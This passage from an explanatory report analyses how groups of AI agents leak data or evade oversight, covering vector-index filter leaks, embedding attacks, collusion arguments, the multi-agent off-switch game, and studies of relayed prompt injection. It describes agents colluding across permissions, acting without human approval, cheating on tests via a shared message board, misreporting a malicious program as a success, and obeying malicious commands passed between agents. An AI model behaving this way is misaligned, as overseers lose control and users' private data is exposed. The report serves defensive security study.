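where ⊕ is an operation on bits in which combining a value with itself gives zero. It also sends R out through a secret output. The published result looks random to anybody without R, so the device is secure alone. But if someone connects the secret output to the second secret input, H₂ becomes R, the two copies cancel, and L = H₁.

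Both examples involve feedback, meaning that information leaves a component and later returns to it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that connecting systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and gave a method of connecting them with feedback that also preserves it. Feedback is common in agent systems. A subagent reports to an orchestrator, which sends new instructions based on the report, and agents with a shared store repeatedly read and rewrite the same material.

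McCullough (1990) showed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that when systems with a stronger property, *restrictiveness*, are connected, the combined system also has it, even with feedback. Roughly, a high input must not change any part of a system's internal state that affects its later low behaviour. The second system in the counting example fails this condition because one high message just before "stop" changes its answer. An untrusted component can still satisfy it if it receives information only from its own level or below and sends information only to its own level or above.

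However, a component that handles several levels at once needs its own proof. Examples are a file server, a search service, and B, which reads salaries and writes totals for general use. It is hard to see how anyone could give such a proof for a language model. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), which cites McCullough's work, argues that authorizing an agent's actions one at a time does not guarantee that the combination is acceptable.

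### How a search index represents text

Suppose the company's index I uses embeddings, as most search indexes for AI systems do. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model called an encoder produces from a piece of text. Common encoders produce 384 to 1,024 numbers per embedding. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so a search for "staff pay" can find a document about salaries that contains neither word.

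To answer a query, the search service embeds it and looks for the nearest stored vectors (nearest-neighbour search), usually returning a fixed number of results, k. Comparing the query with every vector is slow in a large collection, so many services link each vector to others near it and follow the links toward the query, keeping a list of promising candidates as they go. This is much faster but sometimes misses a result. *Recall* is the share of the true nearest k that the search returns.

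Distance measures only relevance, so the service needs a separate permission check. It can filter before retrieval, by searching only the records the agent may read, or after retrieval, by searching everything and discarding the records the agent may not read. Filtering first is simple when the permitted set is small enough to scan. In a large linked index, however, the route to a permitted record may pass through forbidden ones, so removing those can keep the search from reaching it.

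Filtering afterwards leaks information more subtly, through the number of results. Suppose A asks for the ten records closest to "redundancies in the Leeds office" and gets only three, because the filter discarded seven. A can infer that at least seven forbidden records are close to that subject. By varying the question, A could map the subjects of records that it cannot open. This violates noninterference, because deleting the forbidden records (high inputs) would change A's results (low outputs).

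### One index for everyone or one for each role

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measured the overhead of searching only permitted records. They call an index *pure* for a role (a set of permissions that goes with a job) if the role may read every vector in it, and *impure* otherwise. A single global index is impure for nearly everyone. A separate index for each role is always pure, but records shared by several roles must be copied into each role's index.

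A search of an impure index has to fetch extra results to allow for those it will discard. Han and colleagues multiply the number by an inflation factor,

λ = (vectors in the index) ÷ (vectors in the index that the role may read),

rounded up. If an index holds 20,000 vectors and a role may read half of them, λ is 2, and a search for the best two results fetches four. If A may read 1,000 records out of 100,000, λ is 100, and a search for ten results fetches 1,000. Even this may be too few, because the factor is only an average. If A asks about payroll, the nearest 1,000 records may all be forbidden.

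They compared the two designs on a million image vectors, two million vectors from a text collection and 212,404 vectors from Amazon book reviews, using access rules from a benchmark of organizational permissions. The speeds below are for queries by a single role, all with the same basic search setting.

| Data | Roles | Storage with one index per role | Queries per second, global index | Queries per second, one index per role |
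|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 82 | 11.4 times the data | 24 | 5,766 |
| Text collection | 87 | 5.3 times the data | 4.5 | 5,788 |
| Book reviews | 64 | 15.1 times the data | 33 | 3,050 |

On the image data, recall with separate indexes stayed at 0.99 or higher. With the global index, it fell to 0.90–0.93 when the query resembled records outside the role's permissions. So forbidden records affected which permitted records the search found, even though the filter never released a forbidden one.

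Han and colleagues' method, Veda, is a middle option between these extremes. It groups records by which roles may read them, and copies or merges groups within a storage budget. With a budget of 1.1 times the size of the data, it answered between 2,024 and 3,158 queries per second on the three collections, and kept recall at 0.99 or higher on the images. An existing method that checks permissions while searching a single index answered 1,290 queries per second on the images, with recall between 0.94 and 0.97. For roles that may read more than 80% of the data, Han and colleagues use a filtered global index, because few results have to be discarded.

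These experiments measured speed and accuracy, not leakage. But in the impure parts of Veda, forbidden vectors affect the search before the filter removes them, so response times could depend on records that the agent cannot read. Pure indexes remove that dependence, although searches that share a processor may still affect each other's response times.

### When the filter itself fails

All of this assumes that the filter works. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated a filter that sometimes fails, using 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants (customers who share a system but should not see one another's data). One design searched the vectors and then applied the tenant filter in application code. The other put the tenant condition in the database query, so the database applied it during the search. Across 1,000 queries, the first design leaked another tenant's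 data at a rate of 0.2%, and the second leaked none.

The 0.2% depends on which bugs Budigi and Sirigiri chose to model, so it does not estimate how often real filters fail. They also simulated the separate vector database with tables in PostgreSQL, an ordinary relational database, instead of testing a commercial product. Their example query for the second design relies on a tenant condition written into the query, which a programmer could forget to include. PostgreSQL can attach such a condition to the table itself, which protects against that mistake.

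Even a low failure rate offers little protection against agents that search constantly. If each query had an independent 0.2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would reach about 50% after 350 queries.

In the company's case, every earlier coalition included B, but a leak through the index would make B unnecessary. If the index, I, includes payroll records and its filter fails, A can obtain them by searching. The original permissions gave A no way to report what it found, but a working search agent would need one. If the company lets A write its findings to the notes, {A, C} can move payroll data to the outbox, even though neither agent has permission to read the payroll table.

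A correct filter can also fail to separate agents if they all use the same credential, because the database then treats them as a single user and lets each agent read whatever that user may read.

### Access control inside the vectors

Some designers have tried to build the permissions into the vectors, so that the database needs no filter. Each access policy gets a secret transformation, such as a rotation. A trusted server applies it to the policy's records before storing them and to each authorized query before searching. Rotating two vectors the same way leaves the angle between them unchanged, so searches within a policy still work. Records under another policy have been rotated differently, so the query is almost never close to them.

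Another version adds extra coordinates, called an anchor, to every vector. Each anchor has length M, and anchors for different policies are at right angles to each other. If the original vectors have length 1, the similarity of a query and a record (before a scaling that affects all records equally) is at least M² − 1 if they share a policy and at most 1 if they don't. So if M² is greater than 2, every record under the query's policy ranks above every record under any other policy.

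In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested three published access-control methods and a combination of two of them. To test separation, they used 3,600 medical documents under nine policies. Without access control, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of the retrieved passages were forbidden. With each method, both figures fell to zero.

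The methods did much worse at keeping the vectors secret. Nouyep and colleagues gave an attacker matching pairs of original and transformed embeddings, and used a standard statistical fit to estimate the transformation. With 200 to 400 pairs, the attacker could undo it well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten search results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could forge queries for a policy they had no right to use, but only if they could also send vectors to the database without going through the trusted server.

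The attack assumes that a user with access to one policy colludes with the company that runs the database to obtain the pairs for another policy. Nouyep and colleagues present this as a test of what protection remains once such pairs are available, and don't assume that the pairs usually are. They tested research prototypes and knew of none in commercial use.

The database operator could learn which records shared a policy without any pairs. An ordinary clustering program sorted the transformed vectors by policy with scores between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. On untransformed vectors it scored about 0.001. The transformations stopped forbidden retrieval but created a new metadata leak.

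A recovered embedding reveals much of the text's meaning, though not necessarily its exact words, because embeddings must preserve that meaning to be useful for search. Anyone with the embedding and the same encoder can embed a list of guesses and see which comes closest. This works best when there are few possibilities, as when guessing whether a named employee is on a list of redundancies. Nouyep and colleagues also cite earlier attacks that reconstructed inputs from their embeddings. An index of embeddings therefore needs protection similar to that of its source documents.

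### Querying, reading vectors and writing entries

"Access to the index" can mean three different powers, which a designer should assign separately.

| Power | What its holder can do alone |
|---|---|
| Query the index | Retrieve permitted records, and perhaps infer the existence of others from missing results or delays |
| Read the raw vectors | Bypass the filter and, with an encoder, test guesses about any record |
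| Write entries or access labels | Add, alter or hide records, or change who may retrieve them |

Two agents with different permissions can together obtain a record that neither could obtain alone. Suppose agent M can edit access labels but not query the search index, while agent A can query the index but not edit labels. M can mark a payroll record as readable by A, wait for A to retrieve it, and then restore the old label. An administrator who compared the labels before and after would find no difference, so detecting this requires a log of every label change.

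An agent that can write entries can leak data without changing the labels of existing records. If B can add entries to I, it can copy a salary into a new entry that A may read. The filter will correctly release the entry, because it checks the new label, not where the contents came from. If B can also supply the vectors, it can hide data in them while the text looks harmless. A vector of 384 numbers at 32 bits each can hold 12,288 bits, enough for 68 of the credentials in the earlier calculation, though only an agent that can read raw vectors could collect them.

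Many vector databases accept a vector as a query in place of text. One agent might be able to read the vector of a forbidden record but not run searches. It could pass the vector to a second agent that can search but could not have obtained the vector itself. The search would return the permitted records closest in meaning to the forbidden one, and these would reveal roughly what it was about.

An agent that can read raw vectors and another that can add records could together test guesses about forbidden records without an encoder of their own. The writer adds sentences such as "Leeds will lose forty jobs", the service embeds them, and the reader compares the new vectors with those of the forbidden records. If the index uses secret transformations and the writer may add records under the target policy, the known sentences could also supply the pairs that Nouyep and colleagues' attack requires.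 The attack needs 200 to 400 entries, a small number for an agent whose job is to add records. Nouyep and colleagues did not test this because their analysis excluded attackers who insert documents.

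## Arguments about whether subagents would collude

B and C can move payroll data to the outbox only if each does its part. Researchers have argued for years about whether AI systems would cooperate in this way against their operators' wishes, though mostly about systems far more powerful than a company's assistant. Some of their arguments depend on the agents sharing a forbidden aim, while others require only that the agents react alike to the same situation.

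### Why collusion might be fragile

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed treating advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks, instead of as a single agent with its own goals. People could then use some systems to check others. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude to deceive their users, which would make the checks useless. Drexler replied that collusion is fragile and that designers can easily disrupt it.

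Suppose one system proposes a plan with a hidden flaw and ten critics review it. The deception fails if any critic reports the flaw. If each critic has a 90% chance of going along with the deception, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 50 critics, it is about 0.5%.

This calculation depends on the critics being independent, so Drexler recommends critics with different training, knowledge and roles, some of them with opposing objectives. Limited communication makes it harder for them to agree on a plan. If they also keep no record of earlier problems, they cannot build up trust or punish a critic that refused to cooperate. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement of the argument, assigns separate systems to proposing, criticizing, executing and overseeing plans, and leaves the choice of plan to people. Drexler claims only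 that some arrangements prevent collusion, so finding an arrangement that permits it does not refute the argument.

However, one defector is less able to stop a data leak than to expose a flawed plan. The flawed plan succeeds only if all ten critics stay silent, but B and C can leak the payroll data without anyone else's help. If A refuses to take part, nothing changes unless A can see the transfer and report it. Adding agents may also make a leak easier, because any pair with complementary permissions might be enough, and the number of possible pairs rises from 6 with four agents to 190 with twenty.

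One of Drexler's readers objected similarly that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel can find enough allies more easily in a large one. In a reply collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to align with one another. His answer is strongest where a conspiracy has to include nearly everyone.

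### Coordination without communication

When Drexler republished the argument in 2022, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently capable systems would not need to communicate to cooperate. Suppose twenty systems, all much smarter than people, would each do better if they cooperated. Each could model how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. People could not join the arrangement because they could not model the systems well enough.

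Yudkowsky also argued that giving the systems different goals would not prevent this. Imagine two systems that each value gaining control at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If they don't cooperate, people switch both off, and each gets 0. If they do, they avoid this and each has an even chance of gaining control, which is worth 0.5. Cooperation loses its appeal only when their goals are nearly opposite. If each valued the other's success at −1, cooperating would be worth

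0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0,

the same as being switched off.

Drexler objected that dismissing a promising approach to safety "calls for something like a theorem". Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He accepted that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but doubted that such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thought they could, through engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing.

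In Yudkowsky's argument, the agents can collude without communicating, but they must prefer an outcome that their operators would block and predict one another well enough to rely on cooperation.

Copies of one model can predict each other most easily. Adam Jermyn, another participant in the discussion, considered collusion among copies reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. A copy deciding whether to report the others might reason that they will all make the same choice it does. It would then be choosing between every copy reporting and none reporting, and if it preferred the second, it would have no reason to report. Jermyn thought that engineering a model to treat its copies as strangers would help, but that nobody knew how.

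Drexler agreed that designers must often treat several copies as a single source of information. In the earlier calculation, ten critics that always decide alike would go along with the deception 90% of the time, as often as a single critic. But Drexler argued that some restrictions work even on copies. Copies that cannot communicate cannot share new information, and they cannot coordinate the timing of their actions if they also lack a shared clock. Developers can also restart a copy from a saved state many times with different inputs, which makes some deceptions risky for the copy.

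The first of these restrictions matters most for shared data. C cannot work out an employee's salary by predicting B's reasoning, so B would have to pass the number through the notes, a file name or some other channel. Closing those channels would stop copies from sharing it, just as it would stop subagents that are not copies. But copies might settle on a code without communicating. If B hid a salary in a set of timestamps, C might guess the scheme because it would have chosen the same one.

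### Subagents of one system

Drexler's conditions describe systems that designers have deliberately kept apart. Subagents that work for one orchestrator often fail most of them.

| Collusion is harder when… | Subagents of one system often… |
|---|---|
| it needs many participants | need only two, like B and C |
| one refusal makes it fail | can leave out an agent that refuses |
| participants differ in training and goals | run the same model on parts of one job |
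| communication is limited | share files or exchange messages |
| each makes one decision and sees little of the others | take many steps and read one another's results |
| they lack common knowledge of their situation | get their instructions from the same orchestrator |

A developer can change several of these conditions, for example by using models from different companies or removing the shared files. But agents are easier to combine when they understand the same instructions and can read one another's work. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, an online comment on Drexler's earlier forecasts, argues that AI had so far developed in the opposite direction from those forecasts. ChatGPT ran as many identical copies, and well-coordinated copies may be better described as one large agent than as a society of different ones.

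According to the comment, the copies also had no independent persistence. This relates to the main reason to doubt that subagents would conspire, which is that a subagent may exist only for the few minutes its job takes and may have no aim beyond finishing it. Drexler suggested that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, could simulate agents for a short time without having lasting goals. An agent with no interest in what happens after its task has no obvious reason to help others gain control of a database.

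This is a good argument against a long-running conspiracy, but a weaker one against cooperation within a job. Developers now also train models with rewards for completing tasks, so prediction is only part of what shapes them. Suppose the orchestrator asks for a report comparing pay by department, and C can't finish it without individual salaries. The assignment then gives both B and C a reason to move the salaries into the notes. They could do this without a hidden goal if their tendency to finish the work is stronger than their tendency to respect the limits on it.

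### When corrigible agents form an incorrigible group

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, which includes letting people shut it down. Under the definition in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), any subagents an agent creates must also respect shutdown commands. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents may bypass human oversight even when each member would accept it alone.

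*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models an agent that can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Acting is worth u to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows u, but the agent has only an estimate. If the human never makes mistakes, waiting is always at least as good as acting, because the human will block the action whenever u is negative.

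Agrawal and colleagues assume a human who does make mistakes and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) ÷ (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is willing to wait exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β.

An agent that is more confident than this prefers its own judgement to the human's.

When there are several agents, they choose at the same time and cannot communicate. They receive the same actual payoff but may have different beliefs about it, and they know one another's beliefs. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off. In an equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. The group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium includes an agent that would rather act or switch off than wait.

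In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can approve or cancel either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48. With σ² and β both equal to 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so both agents are individually corrigible. Running both campaigns splits the budget, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The first agent expects these payoffs:

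| First agent's choice | Second acts | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent prefers to wait only if the second is switched off, so it does better by acting even if the second waits. When the first acts, the second expects to get 0.10 by acting too and 0.03 by waiting. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is therefore for both to launch their campaigns without asking. An agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

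What matters is how much an agent's action adds, given what the other does. When the second agent acts, the first adds

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂.

The first agent estimates that z has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is therefore 0.16, well below the mean, so the agent does not wait. If the two campaigns' values simply added up, z would equal u₁ and the agent would still wait. Agrawal and colleagues prove that individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group when values add up, but even a small departure from this condition can break the result. For example, an agent with an estimate of 0.4 would stop waiting if running both campaigns brought a fixed bonus of 0.15.

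The assumptions about the human matter just as much. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* similarly reports that the agent in a single-agent model can become incorrigible if the human is not rational, if feedback has a cost or if the game is played more than once.

The advertising agents aren't colluding, since each acts to pre-empt the other. They also don't communicate, share a bad aim or even have the same beliefs. The result is good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss a failure of oversight, but weak evidence that subagents would help one another obtain data.

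The payroll leak is closer to a case in which neither agent's action has value without the other's. Agrawal and colleagues state that individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group in that case, but the definitions in their published paper seem to allow an exception. Suppose both agents are certain that the joint result is worth 2, and β is 1. Each is corrigible alone because its own action is worth nothing. But if the other agent acts, acting is worth 2 and waiting only about 1.76, because the human wrongly refuses 12% of the time, so both agents would go ahead without asking.

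Communication might help agents agree to defer to people in some games. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues includes a simpler example, outside the main model, in which two countries' cyber-defence systems each get a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so systems that could make credible promises might settle on waiting. Drexler's advice to limit communication could therefore make this kind of agreement harder as well as collusion.

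### Group properties and correlated failures

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation uses the off-switch result as one example of a wider problem. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous property that none of them has. Anderson quotes *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), in which Hammond and colleagues warned of "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

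B and C can together send out payroll data that neither could send alone, so the warning's claim about capabilities follows from their permissions. Its claim about goals is harder to establish. Anderson notes that when a group behaves worse than its members would alone, contact with the group may have changed each member, or the group may act as an agent with worse aims than its members have. The first explanation requires agents to influence each other, while the second could hold even if no member had changed.

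Anderson's main argument concerns correlation. Many safety assessments look for a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal in every situation. Anderson argues that misalignment confined to one situation can also be dangerous if many copies meet that situation together. The effect on a pair of agents is easy to calculate. If each oversteps its limits with probability p, and the correlation between them is ρ, the chance that both do so is

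p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is 1%, the chance that both agents fail is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, about 1 in 200 if the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.5, and 1 in 100 if they always fail together. These values are illustrative. Copies with different jobs see different text, so failures in B and C may be less correlated than failures in two copies doing the same job.

Anderson describes two ways such failures could spread. In the first, one agent's ideas or behaviour influence another's, which requires communication but not a prior agreement. In the second, something in a shared environment, such as a file in a company's code repository, sets off the same behaviour in every agent that reads it. The agents need a shared disposition for this, but no communication or plan. This second way is also a reason to use a different model as an agent's monitor, and Anderson recommends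 one from a different family.

The evidence for this argument comes mainly from the agents at OpenAI that exchanged messages through a package store, and Anderson calls the conclusions somewhat speculative. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for those tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests. The agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so contact with other agents may have encouraged existing misconduct more than it caused new misconduct. Anderson cites research by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread of bad behaviour between agents was easy to reduce, and considers correlated failures less dangerous than a coordinated plot.

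Anderson also argues that groups will tend to form around ambitious goals, because an agent that wants more than it can achieve alone has more reason to recruit others. The OpenAI agents seemed to seek one another out mainly after getting stuck, but they still had only the modest aim of finding the answers to their test. With shared data, a modest aim may be enough to make an agent recruit others, since an agent that lacks a permission it needs can't achieve even that aim alone.

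How readily one agent would help another may depend on training. OpenAI believes training models to work as subagents made them more willing to defer to other agents. Anderson would worry less if this were the cause than if models had learned to cooperate without permission as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks.

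## Experiments in which agents pool data or borrow permissions

Researchers have tested how readily agents answer one another's questions, carry out one another's requests and act on what others have saved. In most of these experiments, a researcher or a simulated attacker supplies the harmful aim, so the results show what a group of agents could reach, but not whether the agents would try to reach it on their own.

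### Combining partial tables

Suppose a pharmacy divides its customer records among three agents. Each agent holds the customer numbers and one other column of this table.

| Customer number | First agent: name | Second agent: purchases | Third agent: heart-related insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | John | Blood-pressure monitor, cholesterol test | None |
| 18 | Priya | Running shoes | None |
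| 19 | Tom | Blood-pressure monitor | One |

Anyone with all three columns can match the rows by customer number and infer that John is probably checking himself for a heart problem that no doctor has diagnosed. Two columns are not enough to infer this about John. Without the names, the inference is only about customer 17. Without the purchases, John looks the same as Priya, and without the claims, he looks much the same as Tom.

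Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, use a similar case to introduce what they call compositional privacy leakage. They tested 119 scenarios in which several agents each held a table, and working out a secret required combining the tables. Each agent knew what kinds of data the others held but not the contents. One agent, Alice, running the model Qwen3-32B, questioned the others one at a time and tried to infer the secret. In matching harmless scenarios, Alice combined data that nobody needed to protect.

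The minimal coalition is Alice and the agents whose tables she needs, although only Alice is seeking the secret. The others take part by answering questions that look ordinary.

Patil and colleagues compared five defences. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step about whether to answer, knowing only its own table. The second gave the agents a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions. In the third, which they call a theory-of-mind defence, each agent estimated what the questioner already knew and how it might use the answer. The last two used voting, and a single vote against answering a question blocked the answer. In one, a single agent voted several times on each question. In the other, all the agents shared their histories of questions and answers and voted together.

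In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which Alice learned nothing of the secret, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which she got the full answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List of combinations and earlier questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
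| Reasoning about intent | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent votes repeatedly | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Agents vote together | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

When the models used only step-by-step reasoning, Alice learned at least part of the secret about two-thirds of the time from Qwen and Gemini, and 30% of the time from GPT-5. Reasoning about intent blocked most of these attempts, but it reduced success in the harmless scenarios by about 12 percentage points with Qwen, about 13 with Gemini and only 2 with GPT-5. Voting together did not reduce success in these scenarios compared with step-by-step reasoning. About a third of the harmless attempts failed even under the weakest defence, so refusals probably don't explain all of the failures.

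Patil and colleagues conclude that voting together offers the best balance, but by their own measure, the average of the two percentages, it came first only with Gemini. With Qwen, repeated voting by one agent scored slightly higher (78.7 against 78.4), and with GPT-5 the list of combinations and earlier questions scored higher (78.0 against 77.2). Voting together also requires the agents to share their past answers, so each learns parts of the other tables. This shared history is a new store of data that an attacker could try to read.

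The researchers gave Alice a correct plan for each scenario so the results would measure leakage rather than planning skill. An attacker might do worse without a plan, or better with a model stronger than Qwen3-32B.

### What agents tell one another

Alice had to ask for each piece of data, but agents also send one another data that nobody has asked for. In *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), Lahjouji and Colaco survey the places where an agent can leak private data, including its database queries, intermediate results, memory, messages and final answer. They found no benchmark that covers all of these under a single privacy policy.

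*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured three of the channels through which data can leak: final answers, messages between agents and shared memory. In one example, a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation to the user but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record.

In one study, researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario included a private record with 29 fields, of which the task required three. Five models from 2024 attempted each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. A run counted as a leak if any field that wasn't permitted appeared in an answer, a message or the memory. Another language model detected most of the leaks, and an expert who reviewed 100 of them agreed with 94.

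| Model | Runs with a leak in the final answer | Runs with a leak in messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

In the two-agent version, dividing the work reduced leaks in the final answer from 43.2% of runs to 27.2% across all the models, but leaks occurred in messages in 68.8% of runs and in shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of runs, the leak was only internal, so anyone checking only the final answers would have missed it.

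This standard is strict because it counts a coordinator as sharing too much if it sends its own worker an unnecessary diagnosis, even though nobody outside the system has seen it. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this from an actual breach. The coordinator could already read the record, so these runs don't show a group reading something that no member could read. They do show agents completing the first half of a route like the one from B to C in the company's assistant. The route is complete if the worker can also send data outside. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

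Half of the main scenarios included no attack, and messages leaked in 69.3% of those runs, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks. The agents apparently overshared without anyone manipulating them. A separate test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, found leaks in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but that can't be the reason, because messages in that experiment leaked at least as often without attacks. In the scenarios they chose for testing defences, final answers even leaked more often than internal channels (48% against 31%). The rates depend heavily on the tasks and the set-up, so they are a poor guide to how often any particular system would leak.

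In the defence tests, checking only final answers left the internal channels unprotected. A filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but the internal leak rate stayed at 31%. In another trial, a program designed to remove unneeded fields from messages and memory reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data that the program had removed.

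### The confused deputy

In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy described the *confused deputy*, the classic way that relaying goes wrong. Customers of a shared computer could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that contained both its usage statistics and the customers' billing file. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills.

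The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, because the operators had given it access to the folder for another purpose. It used the operators' permission to carry out the customer's request, without checking whether the customer could have written to the file directly. Hardy's remedy was for the customer to supply a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler would write the customer's output under the customer's authority.

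In the company's assistant, B would be a confused deputy if C asked it for an employee's salary and B wrote the figure to the notes, perhaps because the request looked like part of preparing a report. A language model is especially prone to this mistake because it receives both instructions and data as text, and has to judge from that text who is asking and what the requester is entitled to.

The compiler could have overwritten the bills without the customer, so the two were not a coalition in the strict sense. A relay is a coalition only if each party contributes something the other lacks, such as when one agent has access to a document and another can run programs.

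### Requests from other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents install software that would give an outsider control of the computer, and with it any files the agent's account could open. In the first test, a user sent the instruction directly to an agent that could run commands. In the second, the user asked an innocent question and the agent found the instruction hidden in a document. The third tested a relay between agents. The agent that read the document could not run commands, but it could ask a second agent to run them.

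The study tested 18 models from mid-2025 with six versions of the instruction, running each version up to three times. It counted a model as vulnerable if the attack worked even once. Seventeen models were vulnerable when the instruction came from the user, 15 when it came from the document and all 18 when it came from another agent. The claim that models obey other agents 100% of the time comes from this result, which means only that each model failed at least once.

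Counting how many of the six versions worked on each model gives a more informative picture.

| Model | User asks | Document contains the instruction | Another agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
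| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All 18 models (out of 108) | 80 | 63 | 88 |

The attack worked in 81% of cases when it came through another agent and in 74% when it came from a user. Most of the difference comes from a few models that usually refused when the attack came from a user, such as Llama 4 and the two Claude models. Only six of the 18 models obeyed more versions of the attack from an agent than from a user, while seven obeyed the same number and five obeyed fewer.

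Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the wording changed along with the sender. The command came with urgent, manipulative language when it was in a user's message or a document, but the first agent usually passed on only the command. The second agent had also been told that other agents would call on it to carry out operations. The more cautious models may have refused because of the suspicious language, not because a person sent it. Either way, the safeguard failed when the request went through an intermediary, which matters for any system where one agent reads outside material and another has the powerful tools.

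Limiting the second agent's tools sometimes stopped the attack. With three of the models, the researchers replaced general command access with a tool meant only for testing network connections. Extra commands from users or documents could still get through, but the two-agent attack failed because the second agent extracted only the network address. The two-agent attack worked on all three models when the tool was instead a program normally used to search for files but also able to start other programs.

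Other experiments show how a group can work around a member that refuses. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman et al., 2025) describes a test with AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents. The coding agent refused to write a harmful program. An agent meant for reading files then wrote one and warned against running it. A third agent ran it, which gave an outsider control of the computer.

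The warning did not help because the agent that could run programs did not act on it. In some tests with another framework, CrewAI, the coding agent recognized that a program was malicious and added warnings to it, but still reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program. In another case, a group of agents that had finished its task explored its working folder, found a malicious file and ran it.

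According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the broader finding of this work is that hostile content can take over a group's coordination and cause the group to run code or send out data, even when individual agents do not follow the malicious request. Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile depends on one refusal being enough to stop it, but in the AutoGen case a refusal only moved the work to another agent. The agents had no shared plan to harm anyone, and their aim came from the outsider's content.

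### Instructions that subagents inherit

An instruction can also reach a subagent before anyone sends the subagent a message. Some systems copy the parent agent's memory into each new subagent, so a malicious instruction in that memory reaches every subagent the parent creates. If those subagents copy their memory into new subagents, the instruction spreads to all their descendants.

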